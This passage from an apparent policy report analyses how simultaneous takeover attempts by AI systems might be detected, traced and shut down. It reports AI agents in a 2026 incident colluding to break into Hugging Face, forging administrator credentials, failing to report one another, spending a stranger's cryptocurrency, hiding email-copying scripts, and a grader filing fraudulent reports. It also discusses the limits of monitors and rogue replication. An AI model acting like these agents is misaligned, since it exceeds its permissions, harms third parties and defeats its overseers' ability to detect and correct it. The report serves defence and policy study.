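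OpenAI traces the cooperation to training. It had taught its models to divide work among copies through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to unofficial channels. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply.

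The incident therefore shows that copies of similar models can organise within hours, without instructions to do so, and keep a joint project going for days. This supports the argument from numbers, which assumes that a model's copies will work together. It is much weaker evidence that rival systems would cooperate. One agent lost nothing when another passed its test, so the agents had nothing to compete for and little reason to cheat one another. The investigators saw only a few explicit trades, and no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Two systems that each wanted the whole world would have to agree on how to divide it, and they might not share the habits that made it so easy for the agents to trust one another in July.

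TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes the more dangerous possibility, in which AI systems that already hold different important jobs conspire. These systems could come from several developers. Every developer has commercial reasons to train models to work in teams, so many systems might be in the habit of cooperating even if their goals differed. But systems that help each other with shared tasks might stop when they want something that only one side can have. The agents in the July attack never faced such a conflict.

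### Would AI systems report one another?

Rewards for informers would help only if AI systems were willing to inform, and none of the agents in July reported the attack. When Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, they found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it, but did not report it.

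The agents had no user to talk to and no obvious channel for reports, so their silence does not prove that they wanted to protect one another. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the setting strongly affects behavior. The company measured how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during the same kind of hacking task, and the rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when the company added the instructions and software that surround the model in its ordinary products.

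OpenAI also tested whether a second model would catch such behaviour. In its coding product, a reviewing model can check any action that requires special permission before it runs. OpenAI gave this reviewer a set of records from the July incident, and in these preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The reviewer's job was to look for danger, and the agents had no chance to argue with it or recruit it, as they had done with one another on the message board.

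The investigation was another informal test, because Wijk and colleagues analysed the records using copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in the well over a thousand pages of analysis that the copies produced, but they were not confident that they would have. They did find that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and the analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have made the act sound too serious, since other agents had approved it. This could be loyalty, but it could also be ordinary poor judgement, which the investigators saw often.

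The July silence does weaken one hopeful argument, that a large conspiracy is bound to contain an informer. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a one in a thousand chance of reporting the attack, the chance of at least one report would have been

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

If thousands of AI copies each had an independent one in a hundred chance of reporting a planned takeover, a report would be almost certain. But copies of one model do not decide independently, so if the model is not inclined to inform, thousands more copies will hardly make a report more likely.

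Models trained separately by different developers should make better informers. If each of five such models has a 30% chance of reporting a conspiracy, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. That figure falls closer to 30% the more alike the developers' training methods are. People would also have to believe the informer. In the AI Futures scenario, Elara-3 correctly identifies Agent-4 as an enemy, but the scientists who read its findings cannot tell which of the two systems to trust.

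## How quickly would the attempts be detected and traced?

If no AI system reports the others, people have to find the attackers themselves. They need to notice that something is wrong, recognise that an AI system is behind it, and find out whether there is more than one attacker. These discoveries can come weeks apart, and different organisations may make them.

### Harm, source and number

Hugging Face knew about the July attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and announced the break-in on July 16. A day later, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI still did not know that the intruders were its own agents, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether they had reached any OpenAI data.

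On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. The alert came from a separate intrusion, in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys in an outside account that agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after its own investigation, and had also found the storage account. When the two companies compared findings on July 20, they realised they were probably dealing with a single incident.

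This took some luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone, the company might have needed much longer to connect them with Hugging Face. It also depended on the two companies sharing what they knew, which rival companies or hostile governments might not do.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before the company made the connection. Around May 26, 55 days earlier, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after agents had overloaded a server and taken it down, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

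Counting the attackers can be harder than finding the first one. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and forgery code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Investigators relying only on the key could easily have blamed one group for both intrusions. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the model family mainly responsible for the attack, but it later found another and stopped it on July 29. Investigators could have made the opposite mistake with the spring break-ins that traced back to one testing firm, by treating them as several separate problems.

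### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

A government may have to respond before it knows who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, to see how American officials might handle this. The players acted as members of the National Security Council and advised the president.

The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and equipment in water and power systems, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. RAND did not tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems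 worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
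| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If it wrongly blamed China for an attack by AI systems, it would lose the partner it most needed and might start a war. The misaligned systems in the AI Futures scenario relied on this kind of conflict, and planting false evidence could be an easy way to cause it. With several attackers, more than one suspicion might be correct. The players worried, for instance, that another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter it.

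Some measures made sense to the players regardless of who was responsible, including strengthening the cyberdefences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such measures are especially useful against simultaneous attempts because defenders can start them without knowing how many attackers there are.

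The players said they had no quick way to analyse an AI model, trace it to its owner or tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and the government would have to rely on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too, so officials would need another way to communicate. In all four runs, players wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

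The exercise provides no evidence about how long tracing would take, because the scenario gave the players the answer after a simulated week. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, 15 of them junior, and only 17 were current or former officials. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. The players treated the agents as one opponent, so they never had to work out whether several AI systems with different goals were involved. The results are useful for learning what officials would want to know, but they don't reliably predict what a real government would do.

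RAND's European branch later used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Investigators would also have to consider criminal misuse of this kind, because an AI agent that obeys a criminal and one that obeys nobody could leave very similar traces on a victim's computers.

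### How long it took in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long detection can take, but many of the published dates are for when a company disclosed an incident, which may be long after the company detected it. The table separates detection from disclosure where the dates allow it.

| Case | Interval | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 to July 20 | 9 days | From the attack to tracing it to OpenAI's agents |
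| Attack on Hugging Face | July 20 to July 21 | 1 day | From tracing to public disclosure |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 to September | 67 to 96 days | From the event to OpenAI's discovery of it |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 to September 10 | 84 days | From the event to the government's learning of it |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | April to July 30 | 3 to 4 months | From the earliest break-in to public disclosure |
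| Agent's escape during training at OpenAI | September 20 to September 25 | 5 days | From the event to OpenAI's announcement of a pause |

The nine-day figure depends on when the count starts. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to July 11–13, while California's attorney general, in a lawsuit described below, counts 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between July 9 and July 16. The account of how OpenAI traced the attack also comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7–13, which leaves out the July 19 alert and the investigation that followed.

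The cryptocurrency case is better evidence of slow detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found the wallet during a test, questioned whether it had permission to use it, and decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". This happened in June, but OpenAI did not discover it until September, even though it had the model's written reasoning. The case was one of four June incidents that OpenAI added to its public list in October, three of which it discovered only in August or September. The list then contained 19 incidents, mostly from May and June.

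In another case, OpenAI knew what its agents had done but did not tell the public. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings in early September. OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already reported, and that the field had no clear standard for such reports (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Later that month, OpenAI published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

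Late disclosure makes simultaneous attempts harder to recognise. Each developer sees mainly its own systems, so if several find the same strange behaviour in the same month and keep it private, each may think it has an isolated fault. Hugging Face's public announcement helped OpenAI connect the two investigations in July. Without it, OpenAI's staff would have had less reason to suspect that the passwords they found were part of a larger attack.

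Companies can move faster. OpenAI announced a pause five days after the September escape. In November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent had written the scripts only a few weeks earlier and never ran them.

The public cases may not be typical, however. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) covers the California lawsuit of November 16, which alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 cases public. No court has ruled on these claims. Even if they are false, nobody can calculate a typical detection time from the published cases alone, because those exclude incidents that no one has found yet.

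### Copying against removal

A simple model shows why a few days can matter. All its inputs are invented. Suppose that the number of rogue copies, $N$, doubles every day and that responders can remove at most 10,000 copies a day. Steady daily doubling means that copies are being added at a rate of $N \ln 2$, or about $0.693N$, per day. The total therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = 0.693N - 10{,}000$$

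Removal keeps up only while $N$ is below $10{,}000 / 0.693$, or about 14,400 copies. If responders remove nothing until they have found the attack, and there are $k$ attackers that each start with one copy, the time they have is

$$T = \log_2\!\left(\frac{14{,}400}{k}\right) \text{ days}$$

| Attackers | Copies responders can remove per day | Removal keeps up below | Time until it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
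| 1 | 10,000 | 14,400 copies | 13.8 days |
| 5 | 10,000 | 14,400 copies | 11.5 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,440 copies | 10.5 days |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,440 copies | 8.2 days |

A one-day delay can decide whether responders succeed. If responders to a single attacker start on day 13, they face 8,192 copies and remove them all in about 29 hours. If they start on day 14, they face 16,384 copies and never catch up, and a week later there are about 265,000. OpenAI's nine days in July would have been short enough for the first three rows of the table but too long for the last. The 67 days or more it took to discover the cryptocurrency payment would have been far too long for every row.

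Four extra attackers shorten the available time by 2.3 days, while losing 90% of response capacity shortens it by 3.3 days and losing 99% shortens it by 6.6. It would take 10 attackers instead of one to match the 90% loss, and 100 to match the 99% loss. But only a few AI systems may be able to spread like this, whereas one successful attack on the responders' own tools could disable nearly all of them. Governments should therefore focus more on protecting the people and equipment that would find and remove attackers than on the number of attackers. The July agents came close to reaching responders' tools. Axios reports that they were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

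Extra attackers also make the first alarm likely to come sooner. Suppose each attacker has a 10% chance per day of setting off an alarm that staff take seriously. A single attacker would go unnoticed for 10 days on average. With five independent attackers, the first alarm would come after about 2.4 days on average, which gains responders far more time than the extra attackers take away. But finding all five would take about 22 days on average, by which time even one of them could have grown past the limit. Responders who catch an attacker early should therefore assume that there may be others.

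### Testing the assumptions

The model starts with single copies, but many might escape from a company at once. If 700 copies escaped together, the same number that joined the July attack, responders would have about 4.4 days instead of 13.8.

Daily doubling, however, is probably too fast for copies that must set themselves up on their own hardware. If the number doubled weekly, removal would keep up until there were about 101,000 copies. One attacker would take 116 days to reach that number, and five would take 100. The speed of copying therefore matters much more than whether there is one attacker or five.

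Copying could also run into a shortage of suitable computers. Let $K$ be the largest number of copies that the available machines can run, and suppose growth slows steadily as the copies approach that limit. In the standard equation for such growth, copies multiply fastest when they have reached half of $K$, at a rate of $0.693K/4$ per day. Responders can then always keep up if

$$K < \frac{4 \times 10{,}000}{0.693} \approx 57{,}700$$

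Extra attackers would not raise this limit, because they would be competing for the same machines. But if the responders lost 90% of their capacity, they could be sure of keeping up only if the available machines could run fewer than about 5,770 copies. This gives governments another reason to keep track of large computers.

The attackers may also copy themselves at different speeds. Suppose one doubles its copies every day and four others double theirs every two days. Together they would reach the point where removal fails about half an hour sooner than the fast one would alone. The slow attackers hardly affect the deadline, but they may be harder to detect and may remain after responders have dealt with the fast one.

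Hidden copies are the most serious problem for the model. If responders miss even one copy, it can grow back to 14,400 in 13.8 days. METR examined this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of copies, but gave higher priority to testing general abilities such as adapting to new circumstances. The agents that broke into OpenAI's network on July 19 could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so they did not have to leave anything permanently installed for responders to find.

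METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which copies run without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that agents may want more computing power because developers train them to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and more computing power would help with that. A small rogue deployment inside a company is still far from an independent population that doubles every day, but the company might be the only one with a chance to notice it.

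*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue copies spread from the middle of 2026. The July agents used outside machines to store files and relay commands but kept running on OpenAI's own, so the incident is little evidence of how fast copies could multiply elsewhere. It does show that it's unrealistic to assume a fixed limit on how many copies can be removed each day. OpenAI could stop a large number of agents by ending one test, while investigators might take months to find a few dozen copies on machines rented under false names.

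### Warning signs

Investigators would have more time if they recognised dangerous behaviour before an attack began. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a warning system for this. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. The method distinguishes indicators, the behaviours to watch for, from indications, the documented cases of those behaviours. The paper lists seven indicators.

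| Indicator | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Missing or inconsistent records of a model's reasoning, or invented explanations for what it did |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Different answers under test and in real use, or misleading answers for some users |
| Self-preservation | Hiding errors, resisting shutdown or returning to old behaviour after a safety update |
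| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions or transfers of data |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Good results in training but harmful methods or poor results in new situations |
| Drift | Gradual changes in a model's behaviour, or changes to the model that nobody logged |

One of the paper's examples shows how these behaviours can delay detection. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, which slowed the recovery.

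Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then define warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has seen any of the behaviours, and at Level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, or several studies pointing to the same behaviour. At Level 3 the same patterns appear across different products or uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5 controls no longer work and the harm is large-scale.

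The July incident is hard to place on this scale. It happened during a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed a real company and involved several indicators at once, which suggests Level 4. Officials could lose time arguing about the level. They would do better to judge an incident by where the harm occurs than by where the AI system is running.

Level 3 is the most useful for spotting simultaneous attempts because it involves looking for the same behaviour in different places. It might reveal a shared fault in systems that have never been in contact. But someone would have to collect reports from many companies, and with delays like those of 2026, the pattern might not become visible for months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

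Better indicators would not have been enough in 2026, because OpenAI's staff had already traced the June 27 alert to agents in the test when they let the test continue. They had no rule for deciding when an agent's behaviour was serious enough to stop a test. A rule that required a pause whenever an agent gained unauthorised access would cause false alarms, but pausing a test for a day does little harm compared with missing the start of an attack.

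The institute's working group also recommends monitoring AI systems continuously after release, since earlier tests may miss behaviour that appears later. OpenAI now monitors for misalignment in all its evaluations and reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour. AI models already do some of the checking, but not always reliably. In one of the June incidents that Forlini describes, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, and an automated grader still marked some of the responses as correct. On October 6 another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

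## Could governments and companies shut the systems down?

A company can quickly stop an AI system that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did when it ended its July tests. Copies that have spread to machines in many countries are much harder to stop, and worldwide measures against them would do great harm and might not work.

### Emergency brakes at AI companies

OpenAI changed how it monitors its agents after the July incident. It describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert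 is false, or they must pause the test or training run immediately.

This rule requires a pause when there is uncertainty. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports OpenAI's claim that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a fairly easy test, since OpenAI overhauled the system in response to that attack.

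If everything works, about an hour passes between the first sign and the pause. If copies double every day, as in the earlier example, their number grows by only 3% in that hour. A pause can also do little harm. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer without any known harm to the public. OpenAI also describes suspending internal access to a model that had misbehaved, then restoring access after strengthening the safeguards.

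For now, people decide whether to shut a system down. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI told two members of Congress in a September 2 letter that its engineers were building automated shutdown, and the company's goal is a fully autonomous procedure for severe cases. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, OpenAI also said in the letter that it had already made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. Automated shutdown would save up to half an hour, but it would also turn every false alarm into an interruption. That could matter a great deal if hospitals or banks are using the model, though it matters little in a test.

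The bigger weakness is that the response starts only when the monitoring detects something. Axios describes a trial of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks on every run, 12 on only some runs, and 20 on none, so on an average run it caught between 23% and 47% of them. Repeating the check would not have helped with the 20 it never caught. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, some of which it has since fixed.

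Suppose that a company's monitoring can detect only half of all methods of attack. If five AI systems attack by unrelated methods, the monitoring has about a 97% chance of detecting at least one of them, but only a 3% chance of detecting all five. If all five use the same method, it has a 50% chance of detecting none. A company that catches one attacker should therefore pause its other systems too, at least until staff have checked them in a different way.

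Monitoring also relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes down. Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always accurately describe the model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their written reasoning. Detectors that read a model's internal activity give some protection if this training fails.

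Businesses that use AI agents can buy simpler shutdown tools. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software firm Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the passwords and keys that the agent needs. The switch works as long as the agent depends on keys that the operator controls. It would be less effective against agents like those that broke into OpenAI's network on July 19, because those agents could create their own new administrator credentials.

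In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested a more ambitious approach, in which chips stop working unless they hold a valid licence. If governments let the licences lapse, every AI system on those chips would stop, including any that nobody had found. The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against determined tampering, and countries would have to make sure all advanced AI chips had it. Older chips without the mechanism would keep running.

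### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere

A company cannot switch off copies of its AI system that run on other people's machines. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary RAND study, examines three ways to fight an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer chose measures that could have worldwide effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so the study leaves out local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre.

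The most drastic of the three is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to destroy the computers running the AI system. Each explosion would send out a burst of energy that causes voltage surges in the wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. That can be enough to destroy small components.

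Buildings would block much of the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, leaving 50 volts across the same centimetre, and Vermeer thinks that large data centres may be especially well shielded. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. He doesn't think anyone can learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The attack might harm the power grid, with its long wires, more than the target computers.

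A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150 \text{ explosions}$$

The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to settle after each one, and nobody knows how long. Meanwhile, other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons.

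Even if they held back, people would have crippled the power, communications and computers they needed for the rest of the fight. An AI system with shielded robots or stored backups could return against a much weaker opponent. Vermeer doubts that the pulse is a viable option, and his reasons are convincing. Responders who know where the attacker's computers are can cut the power there instead, and those who don't know have little idea where to aim.

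### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would keep copies of the AI systems from spreading and working together, but it would not destroy them. People would still have to find another way to remove the copies, and they would have to coordinate that work without the internet.

One way to shut the systems down would be to disrupt the routes along which data travels. The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If the largest operators all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list of them. Monitoring systems would probably detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI system could also set up new routes through smaller networks.

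Another target is the directory that translates names, such as a company's web address, into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 main servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington might be able to arrange a shutdown with its allies. But many computers keep copies of directory entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also store the numbers itself and do without the directory, which exists mainly for people's convenience.

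Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it impossible to cut every connection quickly enough to help. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and many smaller routes would remain.

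A partial shutdown could still greatly slow copying. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending a copy takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 billion bits per second, but more than nine days over one of 10 million bits per second. A short message giving the time of an attack would arrive almost instantly over either. Cutting the fastest links would therefore do much more to stop AI systems from spreading than to stop systems already in place from coordinating.

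The cost would be very high, since banks, traffic control, public safety services and industrial machinery all use the internet.

### AI systems sent to fight AI systems

The third option is to release software against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. They would also slow down everyone else using those machines. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

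An AI built to hunt down a rogue system would have to break into computers that the rogue system already controls, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements conflict, because the limits that keep a hunter safe would also hold it back against an opponent that has none. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power machine by machine. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built one for this purpose and tested it against such an opponent.

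People would want a switch to turn the vermin off during the clean-up, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first.

Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only as a last resort. The shutdown would be hard to time, because the AI tools need the network to reach infected machines, but waiting would give the rogue system more time to spread. He concludes that the combination might also fail and that governments should put prevention first. Gruetzemacher, whose framework gives wide shutdowns a larger role, reviewed the paper.

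### When there are several attackers

Cutting power or networks can stop several AI systems at once if they depend on the same supply. Suppose a power cut has an 80% chance of stopping any one of five attackers. If all five run in ordinary data centres on the same grid, they will probably survive or fail together, so the chance of stopping them all stays close to 80%. If each has made its own arrangements, such as a private generator or rented machines abroad, and these succeed or fail independently, the chance falls to $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Such cuts are therefore most useful early, before the attackers have found separate places to run.

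A partly successful shutdown could be dangerous. If a blackout stopped four of five attacking systems, the fifth would have no rivals left and would face people without electricity. Responders would have to be ready to find and stop any remaining system during the blackout, so they would need electricity and communications that don't depend on the public networks.

Several attackers also make hunter AI much riskier. If systems from different companies have rebelled because of a flaw in the way the companies trained them, a hunter trained in the same way may share it. People would then have given another misaligned system hacking skills and a large supply of computers. Suppose people have a 40% chance of regaining control without a hunter, a 70% chance with a trustworthy one and a 10% chance with a flawed one. If $q$ is the probability that the hunter is trustworthy, releasing it makes sense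 when

$$0.7q + 0.1(1 - q) > 0.4$$

which means that $q$ must be above 50%. When a single company's system goes wrong, a hunter from another company might meet that standard. When systems from four companies go wrong in the same week, the coincidence is itself a reason to suspect every system trained by similar methods, including the hunter.

Apparent takeover attempts by several AI systems at once could have a harmless explanation, as when the break-ins in the spring of 2026 were all traced to one testing firm. Investigators would need to find the common cause before anyone decided which AI systems to trust, and they might not have time. In that case, the safer tools are those that make no judgements of their own. Unplugging a cable or running a simple program that cancels passwords does not require trusting any AI system's training.

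### Who may order a shutdown

In its July 2025 report on emergency preparedness, RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It urged AI companies to write escalation procedures and rehearse them. OpenAI has one such procedure, a rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt, but governments have moved more slowly.

The Next Web reported that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. This could stop businesses in Europe from offering a dangerous model, but it might not stop an escaped copy, because that copy is not on the market and its operator, if it has one, may ignore the order.

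California has the most detailed proposal for emergency shutdowns. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court afterward. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified.

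California does not have this power yet. Governor Gavin Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. The following week, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation he wanted passed before he left office. Legislators could start proposing new bills on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

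The power to order a shutdown would apply when a company cannot or will not contain its system. It would be most useful against a company that refuses, because the company could still turn the model off. If the company has lost control of the model's copies, ordering it to act would achieve little, and officials would need help from data centres and network operators, many of them outside the state.

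Two of the plan's legal protections could also hinder the response to simultaneous attacks. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, but a measure that looks excessive for one attack may be necessary for three. They would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, which could be too soon if hidden copies of the systems survived.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes a similar proposal in Congress. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives outlined on November 19, would give the federal government emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects that such phrases leave officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. It also advises companies to find out who can disable each AI system, how long that takes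 and what else would stop working, and to run a live drill where they can.

It is easier to rehearse the decision to shut systems down than the shutdown itself. In the Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, the players only gave advice, and nobody had to disconnect a working data centre. Small live drills would show whether a company can stop a model without also stopping its own security tools.

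For now, the White House relies mainly on recommendations and pressure. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations, and one of its priorities is how companies and government should report and respond to incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force had already told AI companies to report incidents.

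The Super Intelligence Force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. MeriTalk reported 20 incomplete applications between May and August. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected fix their systems. That can work when a company cooperates, but Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Force is not a regulator and that its recommendations would need enforceable rules behind them. In early December, Wasinger and Yang (2026) were still urging the Force to prepare for the failure of other safeguards, in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*.

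### China's emergency system

China has an established system for managing emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the law divides the work into prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. Officials have used the system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies. In February 2025 the government's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines defining four levels of severity and asking companies to monitor their AI services continuously and act quickly when something goes wrong.

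Zhang and colleagues want China to go further and require developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures they would take if tests showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might need stronger protection before release. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It deals mainly with prevention and monitoring, so it could make an emergency less likely but would not settle who should disconnect a system that had already escaped.

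The Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies, so it might be able to order a shutdown faster than the United States could. But Lee and Hedlin note that several bodies share supervision of AI, including the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the planning commission. If several systems attacked through different industries, each body might see only part of the problem and have to agree with the others on a response. The emergency system has practice with floods and epidemics, but these don't deliberately evade containment as misaligned AI systems might.

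### How soon governments would hear

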